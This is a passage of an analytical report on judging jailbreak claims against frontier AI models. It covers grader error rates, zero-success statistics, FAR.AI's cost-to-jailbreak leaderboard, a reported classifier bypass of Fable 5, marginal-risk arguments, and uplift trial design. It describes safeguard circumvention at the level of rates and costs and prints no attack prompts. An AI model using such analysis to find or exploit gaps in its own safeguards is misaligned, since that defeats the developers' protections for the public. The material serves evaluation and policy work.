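Jailbreaking can also make a model's answers worse, a loss that researchers call the jailbreak tax. Timm and colleagues cite Anthropic's 2026 experiments, described earlier, as evidence that this loss disappears as models become more capable. It would be more accurate to say that the loss shrinks, because even Opus 4.6 lost some performance. A small loss could still matter, since a single error in a long procedure could fall on a critical step.

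### How many flagged successes are real?

When a jailbreak rarely works, most of the successes that an automated grader reports may be false. Suppose that a jailbreak succeeds 1% of the time, and that a grader catches 90% of the successes but also flags 5% of the failures. In 10,000 attempts, the grader would flag 90 of the 100 successes and 495 of the 9,900 failures. Only 90 of the 585 flagged answers, or about 15%, would be real successes.

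Timm and colleagues had people label 600 answers to measure their grader's errors. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the failed jailbreaks as successes and missed 23.6% of the successful ones. At those rates, if a jailbreak worked 1% of the time, about a quarter of the flagged answers would be real successes, compared with 97% if it worked half the time. False alarms are therefore a much bigger problem in claims against well-defended models than in claims against weak ones. The sample included 100 answers from GPT-5.5. The grader flagged two of them, both wrongly.

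Human labellers also make mistakes. They first marked five other GPT-5.5 answers as jailbroken, but reviewers who did not know the earlier verdicts reversed all five. Across the whole sample, the reviewers overturned 18 of the 84 human labels that had disagreed with the grader.

A second round of grading can remove many false alarms. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) took answers from Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 that a first grader had marked as successful attacks and gave them to five AI models from different companies. An answer was confirmed if at least four of the five judged it harmful. Between 15.5% and 59.9% were confirmed, depending on the target model and the kind of attack. Across the full set, which also included answers from Fable 5.1, the share rated harmful by a single judge ranged from 20.0% to 66.5%. A raw count of flagged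 answers could therefore be several times too high, and even a re-graded count needs to state who graded it.

### No successes in n attempts, and one success in a hundred

Developers often respond to a jailbreak claim by saying that they tried the technique and it failed. How strongly this counts against the claim depends on how many times they tried. If a jailbreak works with probability p on each attempt, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% gives a p of about 3/n, which statisticians use as an upper limit with 95% confidence. Zero successes in 300 attempts is compatible with a success rate of up to about 1%, and zero in 30 with a rate of up to about 10%. A developer who runs a prompt 30 times without success has therefore not refuted a tester's claim that it works one time in twenty. Companies often quote hours of testing, but the formula can't be applied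 to these unless the companies also report the number of separate attempts.

A high block rate can also overstate how safe a model is. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that Anthropic's new classifier stops Amazon's technique "in over 99% of cases". If a safeguard blocks exactly 99% of attempts and an attacker makes 100 independent ones, the chance that all of them fail is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%.

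That calculation holds only if each attempt has the same 1% chance regardless of what happened before, which is often not the case. A classifier that blocks a prompt will probably block it again, so sending the same words 100 times may achieve little more than sending them once. An attacker who rewrites the prompt after each refusal may have a better than 63% chance, and one who finds a wording that works may be able to reuse it. If the developer closes the attacker's account after the tenth attempt, the overall chance of success falls below 10%. If Fable 5's hand-over feature is switched on, the first block can send the rest of the conversation to Opus 4.8, so the remaining attempts never test Fable 5.

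A public contest in November 2026 shows how poorly an average success rate can describe individual attackers. According to Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, 4,508 people made 5.7 million attempts to break a range of models, and 2.8% succeeded. If every attempt had an independent 2.8% chance, a person who made 100 would have a 94% chance of at least one success. Yet only 1,179 people, about a quarter, succeeded at all. Differences in skill are likely to explain part of the gap, although some people probably gave up early and some models were much easier to break than others.

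### What it costs to break a model's safeguards

A success rate measures how well a jailbreak works once someone has it, not how hard it was to find. Testers can measure that difficulty in time or money. The UK's AI Security Institute has broken every system it tested, so a pass-or-fail result would show no progress. But *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports that the time needed to find a jailbreak rose from 10 minutes to 7 hours for some models within six months.

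FAR.AI's leaderboard, by Timm and colleagues, measures effort in dollars. The team collected 67 jailbreak techniques, mostly adapted from public sources, and combined them into 1,500 attacks, 1,000 assembled at random and 500 designed by an experienced tester. They first tried each attack on eight harmful requests in each of five fields: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. If an attack worked on at least half the requests in a field, they tried it on 24 new ones and then on the full set of 72, where it had to reach the 75% bar for a universal jailbreak.

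| Model | Found among 1,000 random attacks | Found among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average spending per random find | Expected cost of finding the first one, by field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 | $102 to $206 (none found in biology) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 | $307 to $581 (none found in biology) |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | none found | over $14,200 |

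The two cost columns show the average cost per jailbreak and the expected cost of finding the first one. The average is the team's spending divided by the number of jailbreaks it found, so a model looks very cheap to break if many of them are variations on one idea. The expected cost of the first is more informative because an attacker needs only one. It is roughly the price of an attempt, multiplied by the number of attempts needed to test each candidate and by the number of candidates the attacker has to try. It also corrects for near-duplicates and includes about 100 attempts to confirm that a promising candidate is reliable. For Grok 4.5 in cybersecurity, the expected cost of the first jailbreak is $206, while *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's public announcement, gives the average cost of $24.

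The announcement also states that $58 was enough for an attack that extracted harmful information from Grok 4.5 "across every domain we tested". The technical report does not support this for universal jailbreaks, because neither search found one for Grok 4.5 in biology. The grader may be partly responsible. It missed a third of the successful biology answers in the human-labelled sample, and at that rate a biology jailbreak that worked every time would score about 67% on average, below the 75% threshold. The miss rate must vary between attacks, since the expert-designed attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for the older Grok 4.3. Even so, the grader's errors make the absence of universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 weaker evidence that its safeguards held.

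The $14,200 figure for Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is a lower limit calculated from the 3/n rule. It is the same for every combination of model and field in which the team found nothing, so it reflects the size of the search more than the strength of any model. The team left out adaptive attacks, which cost more to run but can succeed where fixed prompts fail. The estimates also assume an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools. Building them would cost extra, though someone with the expert's experience could probably spend less than the random search cost.

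The team tested Fable 5 in the week of July 13, after Anthropic had added its new classifier, so the result can't show whether Pliny or 0DIN broke the June version. The result is also compatible with Hall's eleven jailbreaks, since a prompt that gets a single harmful answer may be catalogued as a jailbreak and still fall far below the 75% that FAR.AI requires.

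## Does it matter if the same help is available elsewhere?

A tester may prove that the named model wrote an answer, that a safeguard should have blocked it, and that the answer is correct. The developer can still reply that an attacker could have got the same help from another source. Anthropic gave this reply in June 2026, when it reported that much weaker models could reproduce the exploit in Amazon's report. People who use this counterfactual-availability argument usually state one premise and the conclusion, but it needs four premises:

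1. An attacker could get the same help from another source.
2. Getting it there would not take noticeably more skill, time or money, or carry a greater risk of detection.
3. An attacker who could not use the jailbroken model would turn to that source.
4. A jailbreak is dangerous only to the extent that it makes harm more likely or more severe than it would otherwise be.

Therefore, the jailbreak adds little danger.

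The argument is valid. If the first three premises are true, taking the jailbroken model away would leave attackers about as capable as before, and under the fourth premise, that means the jailbreak wasn't dangerous. Anthropic's tests support only the claim that the same help is available elsewhere. They don't show how much effort it takes to get that help from other sources, or whether attackers would make that effort. The fourth premise is a decision about what "dangerous" should mean, so no test could establish it. Someone who holds a developer responsible for whatever its model helps people do will reject this premise, however many other models can give the same help.

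### Marginal risk and open models

The argument became prominent in a debate about open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and run. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, observed that critics and defenders of these models often failed to address each other's arguments. Critics pointed out that an open model could give accurate information about pandemic viruses, and defenders replied that the same information was on the internet. Kapoor and colleagues proposed that both sides estimate marginal risk, meaning the risk that open models add beyond that of closed models or older technology such as web search.

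"On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models" sets out a six-step framework for assessing risk. An analyst names the threat and the likely attackers, describes the existing risk, and describes the existing defences. The analyst then presents evidence that the new model adds risk, considers how easily defenders could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. The paper applied these steps to seven studies of misuse and judged six of them incomplete, because they could not by themselves show an increase in risk. It did not conclude that the six were wrong.

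One of their worked examples is the automated search for software vulnerabilities, which was also at issue in the Fable 5 dispute. They rated the marginal risk of open models as low. Attackers already had fuzzers, which feed a program unexpected inputs until something breaks, and free toolkits such as Metasploit. The team also knew of no evidence that malicious users had automated the search with open models.

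That rating described the models of early 2024 and is now out of date. Fortune (2026) reports that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the simulated networks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test hacking ability. Kapoor and colleagues had stated that their conclusion assumed defenders would keep better access to the best tools than attackers, and that improving models would not dramatically change the balance between the two. A classifier that stops ordinary programmers from reviewing their own code weakens the first assumption.

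### What developers' policies say about rivals

Large AI developers publish safety frameworks, which set out when a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. At least six of the thirteen frameworks published by October 2025 explicitly or implicitly let the developer take account of what its competitors have released, according to *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

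OpenAI has the most explicit clause, which lets it relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* requires the company to first confirm that the risk landscape has changed, announce the adjustment, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google's September 2025 framework let it lower the recommended security for a model that was not meaningfully more capable than public models with weaker security. Google issued a new version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), in April. Microsoft considers how much a model adds to currently available tools, including open-weight models.

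Meta's 2025 framework gave the most weight to whether the same help was available elsewhere. A model reached its "critical" threshold only if a catastrophe "would not occur without this particular model". Read literally, this rule means two equally dangerous models would each keep the other below the threshold. Williams and colleagues found it unclear how Meta applied the rule. The company's later *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* compares each new model with a "reference class" of similar models from Meta and other companies.

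Amazon's policy is especially relevant because its researchers reported the Fable 5 bypass. *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, reproduces Amazon's threshold for cyberattacks. A model crosses the threshold if it gives a moderately skilled person material help, beyond other publicly available research or tools, to discover new, high-value vulnerabilities and to automate their exploitation. The researchers tested Fable 5 only on known or planted flaws, so their test did not demonstrate a dangerous capability by the standard Amazon sets for its own models, although it may have been a good reason to look for one.

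Until Anthropic rewrote its policy in February 2026, it said the company might lower its required safeguards if a competitor passed a danger threshold without equivalent protection, because Anthropic's own contribution to the risk would then be small. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. If Anthropic judges that AI systems like its own pose a high absolute risk, but goes ahead partly on the argument that it adds little to that risk, it must publish a comparison with competitors and explain how that affected the decision. If the argument plays a major role, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* preferred this candour to promises the company would not keep, but worried that other developers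 would use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

These policies set general levels of protection, so they don't settle a dispute about a single jailbreak. A company that wants to relax its safeguards has to assess a rival's overall abilities and protections, which Williams and colleagues doubt companies can do reliably from outside. It is much easier to check whether a rival model can find the same five flaws in the same code.

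### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

The Log4Shell example shows how much the answer depends on the date. The flaw was in Log4j, a free component that many programs use to record events, and it let an outsider run commands on other people's servers. A jailbreak that revealed it in December 2021 would have been grave, because an attacker could have used it to break into servers across much of the internet. On Anthropic's draft severity scale, the same jailbreak would get the lowest rating now that any scanner can find the flaw. Anthropic explains that "the baseline moved", while the model's behaviour was the same in both cases.

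The availability of help elsewhere makes a model's output less worrying only if it is the same help. Telling someone in 2026 that Log4j once had a serious flaw, known as Log4Shell, gives them nothing new. But some organisations never update their software, and a model that located their servers and broke into them through Log4Shell would be doing far more than finding the flaw, and a scanner would be a poor substitute for it.

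The example is less useful for judging the technique. Log4Shell is almost certainly in a current model's training data, so the model could name the flaw whether or not it could discover similar ones. The zero rating is right for this answer, but we can infer almost nothing from it about what the same prompt would produce on code whose flaws nobody has yet found.

Any verdict about availability also needs a date, because the help available elsewhere changes. A dangerous jailbreak may become redundant within days if a competitor releases an open-weight model that provides the same help. The original claim would still have been correct when the tester made it.

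### Choosing a baseline

The verdict can depend on the baseline even when everyone agrees on the date. The table applies five possible baselines to the list of flaws in Amazon's report.

| Baseline | Could an attacker have got the same list? | Main difficulty with this baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Web search | Partly. The known flaws had public records, but the planted ones did not. | It ignores tools that any competent attacker already uses. |
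| Standard security tools | Probably for many of the known flaws. Neither side published results for the planted ones. | An expert may have to sort the real flaws from the false alarms. |
| Weaker closed models | Yes, according to Anthropic's tests. | Their developers can monitor, patch or withdraw them. |
| Open-weight models | Yes, according to Anthropic's test of Kimi K2.7. | Running a large one takes hardware and some skill. |
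| Other jailbroken models | Almost certainly, since weaker models were enough. | Every jailbreak becomes an excuse for the next. |

The jailbreak gave an attacker some help beyond what web search offers, but almost none beyond what an open-weight model offers. Anthropic's draft scale compares a jailbreak with scanners, fuzzers, public exploit toolkits and "comparable publicly deployed resources", which covers most of the table. The scale doesn't specify whether a rival's model counts only in its normal state or also after someone has jailbroken it.

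The argument is strongest when the same help is available from an open-weight model. Kapoor and colleagues note that developers cannot take back a model once people have copied it, and by default cannot see what people do with it. An attacker who switches from Fable 5 to another company's closed model may face that company's classifiers and lose their account. An attacker who downloads an open-weight model avoids both risks, and so may even prefer it to a jailbroken Fable 5.

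Counting other jailbroken models leads to an absurd result. Suppose that two equally capable models are jailbroken on the same day, and that no other model comes close to them. Each developer can truthfully say that its jailbreak made no difference, because attackers could have used the other model. Yet attackers are far better off than before. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker who spends time in five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. Each mine owner could say that the worker would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. Assessing the two jailbreaks together, against a world in which neither had happened, avoids the absurd result.

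This suggests that the baseline should include only the alternatives that the decision-maker cannot remove. Anthropic cannot restrict GPT-5.5, so it can reasonably count GPT-5.5 as available when deciding how urgently to patch Fable 5. The US government could restrict both models, so the existence of GPT-5.5 gives it a weaker reason to leave Fable 5 alone. But the government cannot recall a Chinese open-weight model such as Kimi K2.7 once people have downloaded it. Katie Moussouris of Luta Security similarly argued in June that export controls could not reach foreign and open-weight systems. The result for Kimi K2.7 should therefore have mattered more to the Commerce Department than the results for the seven American models.

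The baseline also depends on who the attacker is. According to the Frontier Model Forum, company thresholds for cyberattacks mostly concern people with little skill and generally leave out highly skilled, well-resourced groups. But Reuters reported that the Commerce Department's letter named foreign military intelligence as the danger. Such agencies already have expert staff and their own tools, so a short list of known flaws would help them even less than it would help a novice. They would benefit only if the jailbreak gave them something that neither their experts nor other models could, and nobody has published evidence on whether it did.

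### Would attackers find and use the alternative?

One objection to "it's all on the internet" is that the same help can take more skill or time to get elsewhere. The steps of a difficult attack might be scattered across a hundred technical papers, a few of them wrong. A model that picked out the correct steps and put them in order would save an attacker months of work, even though all the steps were already online.

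Anthropic's draft scale gives a lower rating when a jailbroken model mixes good answers with bad ones and only an expert can separate them, because the attacker still has to supply the judgement that the model was supposed to replace. The same test should apply to the alternatives. Suppose that Fable 5 lists five real flaws, and a rival lists the same five among 200 false alarms. Both have identified the flaws, but an attacker using the rival has to check 205 reports to find them. Anthropic did not publish the false alarms of any model in its comparison, so its results can't rule out such a difference.

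A defender of the argument can accept all this and still use it. The comparison should be between two people attempting the same task, one with the jailbroken model and one with the best alternative, rather than between the model's answer and the contents of a library. If both finish in about the same time, the objection fails. Studies with human participants and control groups make this comparison directly. For a short list of flaws in a small program, a simpler test would do, such as giving each model the code and counting the hours an engineer needs to confirm what it reports.

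Attackers might also fail to switch to the other model. Williams and colleagues argue that a company could lower its safeguards to a rival's level without adding to the risk of misuse only if attackers know the rival model is useful to them, can switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using the two models together. They consider the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold, since models have different strengths and an attacker could use each for the part of a task it does best.

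In a jailbreak dispute, the concern about awareness is probably the weakest of the three. Someone able to find or buy a jailbreak for Fable 5 has very likely heard of open-weight models. Combining models is a more serious concern, because testing each model separately would miss it. Evaluators can address this by letting the baseline team use any mixture of tools it likes and giving the other team the same tools plus the jailbroken model.

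### A baseline that only rises

If each new model only has to be not much more dangerous than what is already available, the industry can become much more dangerous without any single model counting as dangerous. Suppose a regulator acts only against models that raise attackers' scores on a test by at least 10 points over the best existing tool. Attackers start at 20, and five successive models raise their scores to 28, 36, 44, 52 and 60. Each release adds only 8 points, so the regulator never acts, even though scores rise by 40 points in total.

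The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) calls this "risk creep" and warns that one irresponsible release can shift the baseline for everybody. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that developers use different baselines, which makes a gradual rise in risk across the industry harder to notice. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts that comparing a new model with existing ones can be useful, but calls it a "slippery slope" for developers of open-weight models to compare each release with their own previous one. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) warns that if companies also count the models they expect rivals to release, each may act recklessly because it assumes the others will.

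One answer is to keep the baseline fixed as new models are released. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* distinguishes a baseline without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, from one that includes the most dangerous models already available, and recommends that developers state which they are using. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) uses the first kind. For crimes such as ransomware attacks on small companies, it estimates the risk as if attackers gained nothing from AI, and then how much AI adds. Anthropic's policy also fixes the baseline in one place, its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, which depends on what a team could do with a current model that it could not have done with the best models of 2023.

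Freezing the baseline has drawbacks too. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members are the companies concerned, argues that a developer could not keep to a fixed standard for long while others ignored it, and that threats also change for reasons unrelated to AI. The first point serves its members' interests but is plausible. A frozen baseline would also do little to separate serious jailbreaks from trivial ones, because by 2026 almost any capable model, jailbroken or not, would look dangerous next to the tools of 2023.

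A government needs the frozen baseline to decide whether AI as a whole has made cyberattacks too easy and whether to regulate every developer. When the decision is whether withdrawing one model would make anyone safer, it needs the current baseline. Using the current baseline for this purpose doesn't imply that the general level of risk is acceptable. Anthropic's policy allows for both baselines, since the company promises to say when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other developers' models.

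Some critics reject marginal risk altogether. A forum post called *Marginal risk is BS* describes a virus laboratory so badly secured that it has a 1% chance each month of causing a pandemic. Other careless laboratories would not excuse this one. But Williams and colleagues point out that accidents and misuse add up differently. A second leaky laboratory roughly doubles the chance of a leak, whereas a second copy of the same instructions gives nothing new to an attacker who already has the first. The laboratory comparison works well against a developer whose model might cause harm by accident, but less well against one whose jailbroken model repeated what an attacker could already download for free.

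A rising capability baseline also does not necessarily increase risk. When a tool that finds a certain kind of flaw becomes common, defenders can use it too, and attackers cannot use the flaws that defenders repair. Kapoor and colleagues included defences in their framework for this reason. Defenders' access to the tool gives little protection, however, when attackers get it first or when software takes years to update.

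### Recognising a flaw is easier than finding it

Comparison tests usually take place after the event, when the testers know which program has the flaw and often which part of it. If they give a rival model that part alone and ask whether anything is wrong, it only has to recognise the flaw, while the jailbroken model may have had to find it in a much larger body of code.

The difference can be large. A program might have 10,000 functions (small self-contained pieces of code), one of which has a serious flaw. A rival model might identify the flaw when testers show it that function, but also raise a false alarm on 5% of sound functions. It would look as good as the frontier model in the comparison test. If it were run on the whole program, though, it would report about 500 functions, and someone would have to work through them to find the flawed one.

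How much this undermines Anthropic's results depends on how its testers set the task. Amazon's researchers had picked code that they knew contained flaws, so Fable 5 also had considerable help. A rival given the same files and request would have had an equally easy task, but the comparison was unfair if Anthropic's testers told the other models what to look for. Anthropic could settle this by publishing its prompts. Either way, the planted flaws are the more informative part of the test, because a model may remember a known flaw from its training data.

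### What else could the technique unlock?

The most serious objection is that a demonstration shows only what the tester tried. Weaker models matched Fable 5 on the easy targets in Amazon's report, but they might not match what the same technique would get from Fable 5 on hard ones. A technique that bypasses a safeguard to get something harmless still shows that the safeguard can be bypassed, and we would want to know whether it also works for dangerous requests.

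Anthropic and its defenders have two replies. Some deny that the safeguards protect much that isn't available elsewhere. According to CyberScoop, the security specialists behind the June open letter took this view after comparing Mythos-class models with others they used every day. That view is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's own claims for Mythos 5, and with Mythos's results on the UK institute's simulated networks. The better reply is that Fable 5's safeguards don't block everything with equal force. Anthropic says the technique reached only into the safety margin. A prompt that unlocks ordinary code repair may fail completely when the task is to build a working attack on a well-defended system.

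Whether it fails is a matter of fact, and a test could find out. The right tasks are ones that the frontier model can do and the alternatives cannot, because on those tasks the counterfactual-availability argument has nothing to work with. The testers would run three systems on them: the public model with the jailbreak, the best available alternative, and an unsafeguarded model, meaning the same frontier model with its refusals and classifiers removed or reduced. The share of the frontier model's advantage that the jailbreak recovers is then:

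recovered capability = (jailbroken score − baseline score) ÷ (unsafeguarded score − baseline score)

Suppose the jailbroken model scores 24, the baseline 20 and the unsafeguarded model 60. The jailbreak has gained 4 points out of a possible 40, so it has recovered 10% of the unsafeguarded model's advantage over the baseline. The baseline scores above zero because few tasks are entirely beyond the weaker model. If the jailbroken model had scored 20, the result would have been 0%, and the developer's argument would hold for hard tasks as well as easy ones. If it had scored 60, the result would have been 100%, and it would hardly matter that the first demonstration was trivial.

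The formula is an illustration, not an established standard, and its result depends on the choice of baseline. If the alternative were web search with a score of 2, the same jailbreak would recover 22 points out of 58, or 38%. If each score came from one attempt at each of 100 tasks, random variation could easily produce a gap of 4 points, and testers would need more than 800 tasks to be reasonably confident that the gap was real. Testers should also report which tasks the jailbreak unlocked, because an average of 10% might mean slightly better answers on every task, or a complete attack on a power grid and nothing else. If the unsafeguarded model scores no higher than the baseline, the formula is meaningless because the frontier model has no advantage for a jailbreak to recover.

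Only the developer, or someone it gives special access, can measure the score without safeguards. Mythos 5 is a natural substitute for an unsafeguarded Fable 5 because the underlying model is the same, but it keeps some safeguards and might score too low, which would make the jailbreak look more powerful than it is. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* points out that a score without classifiers describes a model the public cannot access, and that Anthropic can retune the classifiers at any time. The unsafeguarded score is therefore only an upper limit, and the jailbroken score applies only to the safeguards in place on the day of the test.

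### Conditions for a fair comparison

Either side can bias such a test. A developer can choose a strong baseline and put little effort into the jailbreak, while an accuser can choose a weak baseline and spend weeks perfecting the prompt. Four conditions would prevent most of this.

- **Same tasks.** Every system gets the same files, the same instructions and the same hints, or none.
- **Same effort.** Every system gets the same number of attempts, the same computing budget and the same amount of skilled human help. Amazon's researchers turned Fable 5's output into test scripts by hand, so a rival's output should get the same treatment. The person who discovered the jailbreak should be the one to apply it, or at least agree that the testers applied it properly.
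- **Blind grading.** The graders do not know which system produced an answer, and someone removes any wording that would give it away.
- **Tasks fixed in advance.** Both sides agree on the tasks before anyone sees a result, so that neither can drop the ones that went badly.

The baseline should also be fixed in advance. A developer that tries eight rival models and reports whichever one succeeds gives the baseline eight chances, while a real attacker might not know which model to choose. This does not affect Anthropic's result for the exploit demonstration, which all eight models reproduced. But it would matter a great deal on hard tasks, where one model out of eight might succeed by luck.

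## How should a study measure how much a model helps an attacker?

Comparing two models can show that they find the same flaws, but not how much either one helps a person. Researchers measure that with human uplift studies, which give some participants an AI model and others only their usual tools, then compare how well the two groups do the same task. Most of these studies are randomised controlled trials, the method medical researchers use to test drugs. Uplift studies give the most direct evidence of how much a model helps, but they usually take months, and most disputes about a jailbreak need to be settled sooner.

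### Designing a trial

Designers begin with a threat scenario that specifies the attacker, their goal and their resources. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon-led study in which novices planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. For all but the nuclear attacks, the imagined attacker worked alone with $7,500 and wanted to cause at least 100 casualties. The scenario limits what the result can be used for. A trial built around a lone novice would provide little evidence about the danger from foreign military intelligence, which the Commerce Department reportedly named in the Fable 5 dispute.

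Real attackers don't volunteer for studies, so researchers recruit people with similar skills. Gupta and colleagues set a minimum and a maximum level of knowledge for each field. For biology, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the subject. The team invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 participants. Experience with AI also matters. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 people who run uplift studies. One of them expected someone new to AI to gain little from a model at first and perhaps much more six months later.

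The study then assigns access to the model at random. If participants chose for themselves, the most skilled or motivated might all pick the AI group and make the model look more useful than it is. Even with random assignment, chance can leave one group stronger in a small study. *Beyond Automation* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reduced this risk by sorting 40 people into pairs with similar experience of penetration testing (attacking a system with permission, to find its weaknesses). The researchers then randomly chose one member of each pair to have access to AI.

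The comparison group gets the tools that an attacker would otherwise have, and the researchers have to make sure the group uses nothing else. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong, Kleinman and colleagues gave 153 novices eight weeks in a real laboratory. The comparison group could use search engines and YouTube, but the team blocked AI models on the group's devices and network. Even so, 4 of the group's 76 members later reported occasionally using AI tools to study. Enforcement would be harder in a jailbreak trial because the researchers would have to block one model while allowing its rivals, which are now among the best other tools available to an attacker.

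Participants can't build a real weapon, so researchers choose a harmless stand-in task that needs similar skills. Hong and colleagues had people attempt the main steps of producing a virus, but used one that does not cause disease. In cybersecurity, participants usually attack a closed network built for the purpose. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026), Vaccaro, Song and colleagues say researchers should show that success at a stand-in predicts success at similar tasks before drawing conclusions from it. Nobody can complete that check for the weapon itself, so some doubt always remains.

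Choosing an outcome measure involves a trade-off between realism and sensitivity. Hong and colleagues counted people who completed three linked laboratory tasks. Completing all three is convincing evidence of ability, but it was so rare that the trial recorded only nine cases. Gupta and colleagues had experts score written attack plans for accuracy, completeness and likelihood of success. This gives every participant a score, but a good plan is still far from a working weapon. Yu and colleagues used a measure between these two, awarding 1 to 8 points for each proven security weakness according to its severity.

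Graders should not know which group a piece of work came from. In the laboratory trial, two couriers who had no part in the grading collected the groups' samples and mixed them together. Participants, however, always know whether they have an AI model, and those who expect it to help may try harder. Paskov and colleagues write that researchers must choose whether to minimise that effect or accept it as part of how people really use AI.

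Finally, the researchers register a plan before they collect data, stating the main outcome, the analysis and how large a difference would count. Otherwise they could measure a dozen outcomes and report the one they liked. The plan needs to state the size of the difference because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, companies' safety policies refer to "significant" or "material" uplift without an agreed meaning. Gupta and colleagues required a difference that was statistically significant and covered at least 10% of the scoring scale. Plans sometimes have to change, as when Hong and colleagues cut the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure after their trial ended. They did this before learning who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the new figure to favour either group.

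### Percentage points, ratios and hours saved

Suppose 10% of people complete a task without the model and 20% complete it with the model. The absolute difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is 2. Vaccaro and colleagues prefer the ratio because it allows comparisons between tasks with different scoring systems.

A large ratio can mean few extra successes when the base rate is tiny. If a model raises the success rate from 1 in 1,000 to 5 in 1,000, the ratio is 5, but 1,000 people who try will have only four more successes. If it raises the rate from 40% to 60%, the ratio is just 1.5, but the same number of people will have 200 more successes. Four extra successes could still be intolerable if each one might kill thousands of people. A decision-maker therefore needs the absolute difference and estimates of how many people would try and how much harm each success would do.

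When nobody in the comparison group succeeds, the ratio becomes infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a sign that the model has given people an entirely new ability and deserves the closest scrutiny. In a small study, an infinite ratio may be luck. If the true success rate is 5% in both groups, there is a 36% chance that all 20 people in a comparison group fail, and a single success in the other group is then enough to make the ratio infinite.

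Measuring time saved can reveal help that completion rates miss, but researchers have to decide how to treat people who never finish. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), a RAND trial for the UK's AI Security Institute, compared the speeds of participants who completed a hacking challenge. This comparison can mislead if the model enables weaker participants to finish. Suppose ten people have eight hours each. Without a model, five finish in four hours and the other five don't finish. With it, the first five finish in three hours and the others in seven. The model helped everyone, but the average time among finishers rises from four hours to five. Counting each non-finisher as having taken the full eight hours corrects this, and the average falls from six hours to five. Hong and colleagues used a measure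 of this kind.

### How many people a study needs

The required number depends mainly on the size of the difference that the researchers want to detect. Two conventions set the acceptable risk of error. Testing at the 5% level means accepting a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power means having an 80% chance of detecting a difference of the chosen size if it exists. For two groups with success rates p₁ and p₂, the number needed in each group is approximately:

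n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

The figures 1.96 and 0.84 come from the 5% level and the 80% power. Telling 10% from 20% takes 7.84 × (0.09 + 0.16) ÷ 0.01, or about 200 people per group, and telling 5% from 10% takes about 430. The rate doubles in both cases, but the smaller difference is harder to distinguish from chance.

Many studies are much smaller. Among the 16 that Paskov and colleagues discussed with their interviewees, the median size was 110 participants. A study of that size, split into two equal groups, is large enough to detect a rise from 10% to about 31%, but not a rise from 10% to 20%.

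Experts disagree about which error to guard against. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends a 0.5% significance level for new claims about AI's effects, because false alarms in a young field can set bad precedents. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that missing a real danger is worse than raising a false alarm, and recommend the usual 5% level with 95% power. Either the stricter level or the higher power raises the number of participants needed to tell 10% from 20% to about 330 per group, and using both raises it to about 500. In a dispute over withdrawing a widely used model, both errors have serious consequences, which is a reason to run the larger study if there is time.

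Testing each person twice would reduce the number of participants needed, but people may do better the second time because they have had longer to work. Gupta and colleagues had one group write attack plans without the model on the first day and revise them with it on the second. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the improvement may have come from the extra day's work. The team partly guarded against this by also requiring an improvement among people who had used the model from the start.

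*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) instead treats such studies as descriptions of how people work with AI, for which strict rules about statistical power matter less. Watching a few novices closely can show where they get stuck and whether a model gets them past that point, but it can't reliably estimate how many more would succeed with the model's help, which is what someone deciding whether to restrict a model needs to know.

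### What a null result rules out

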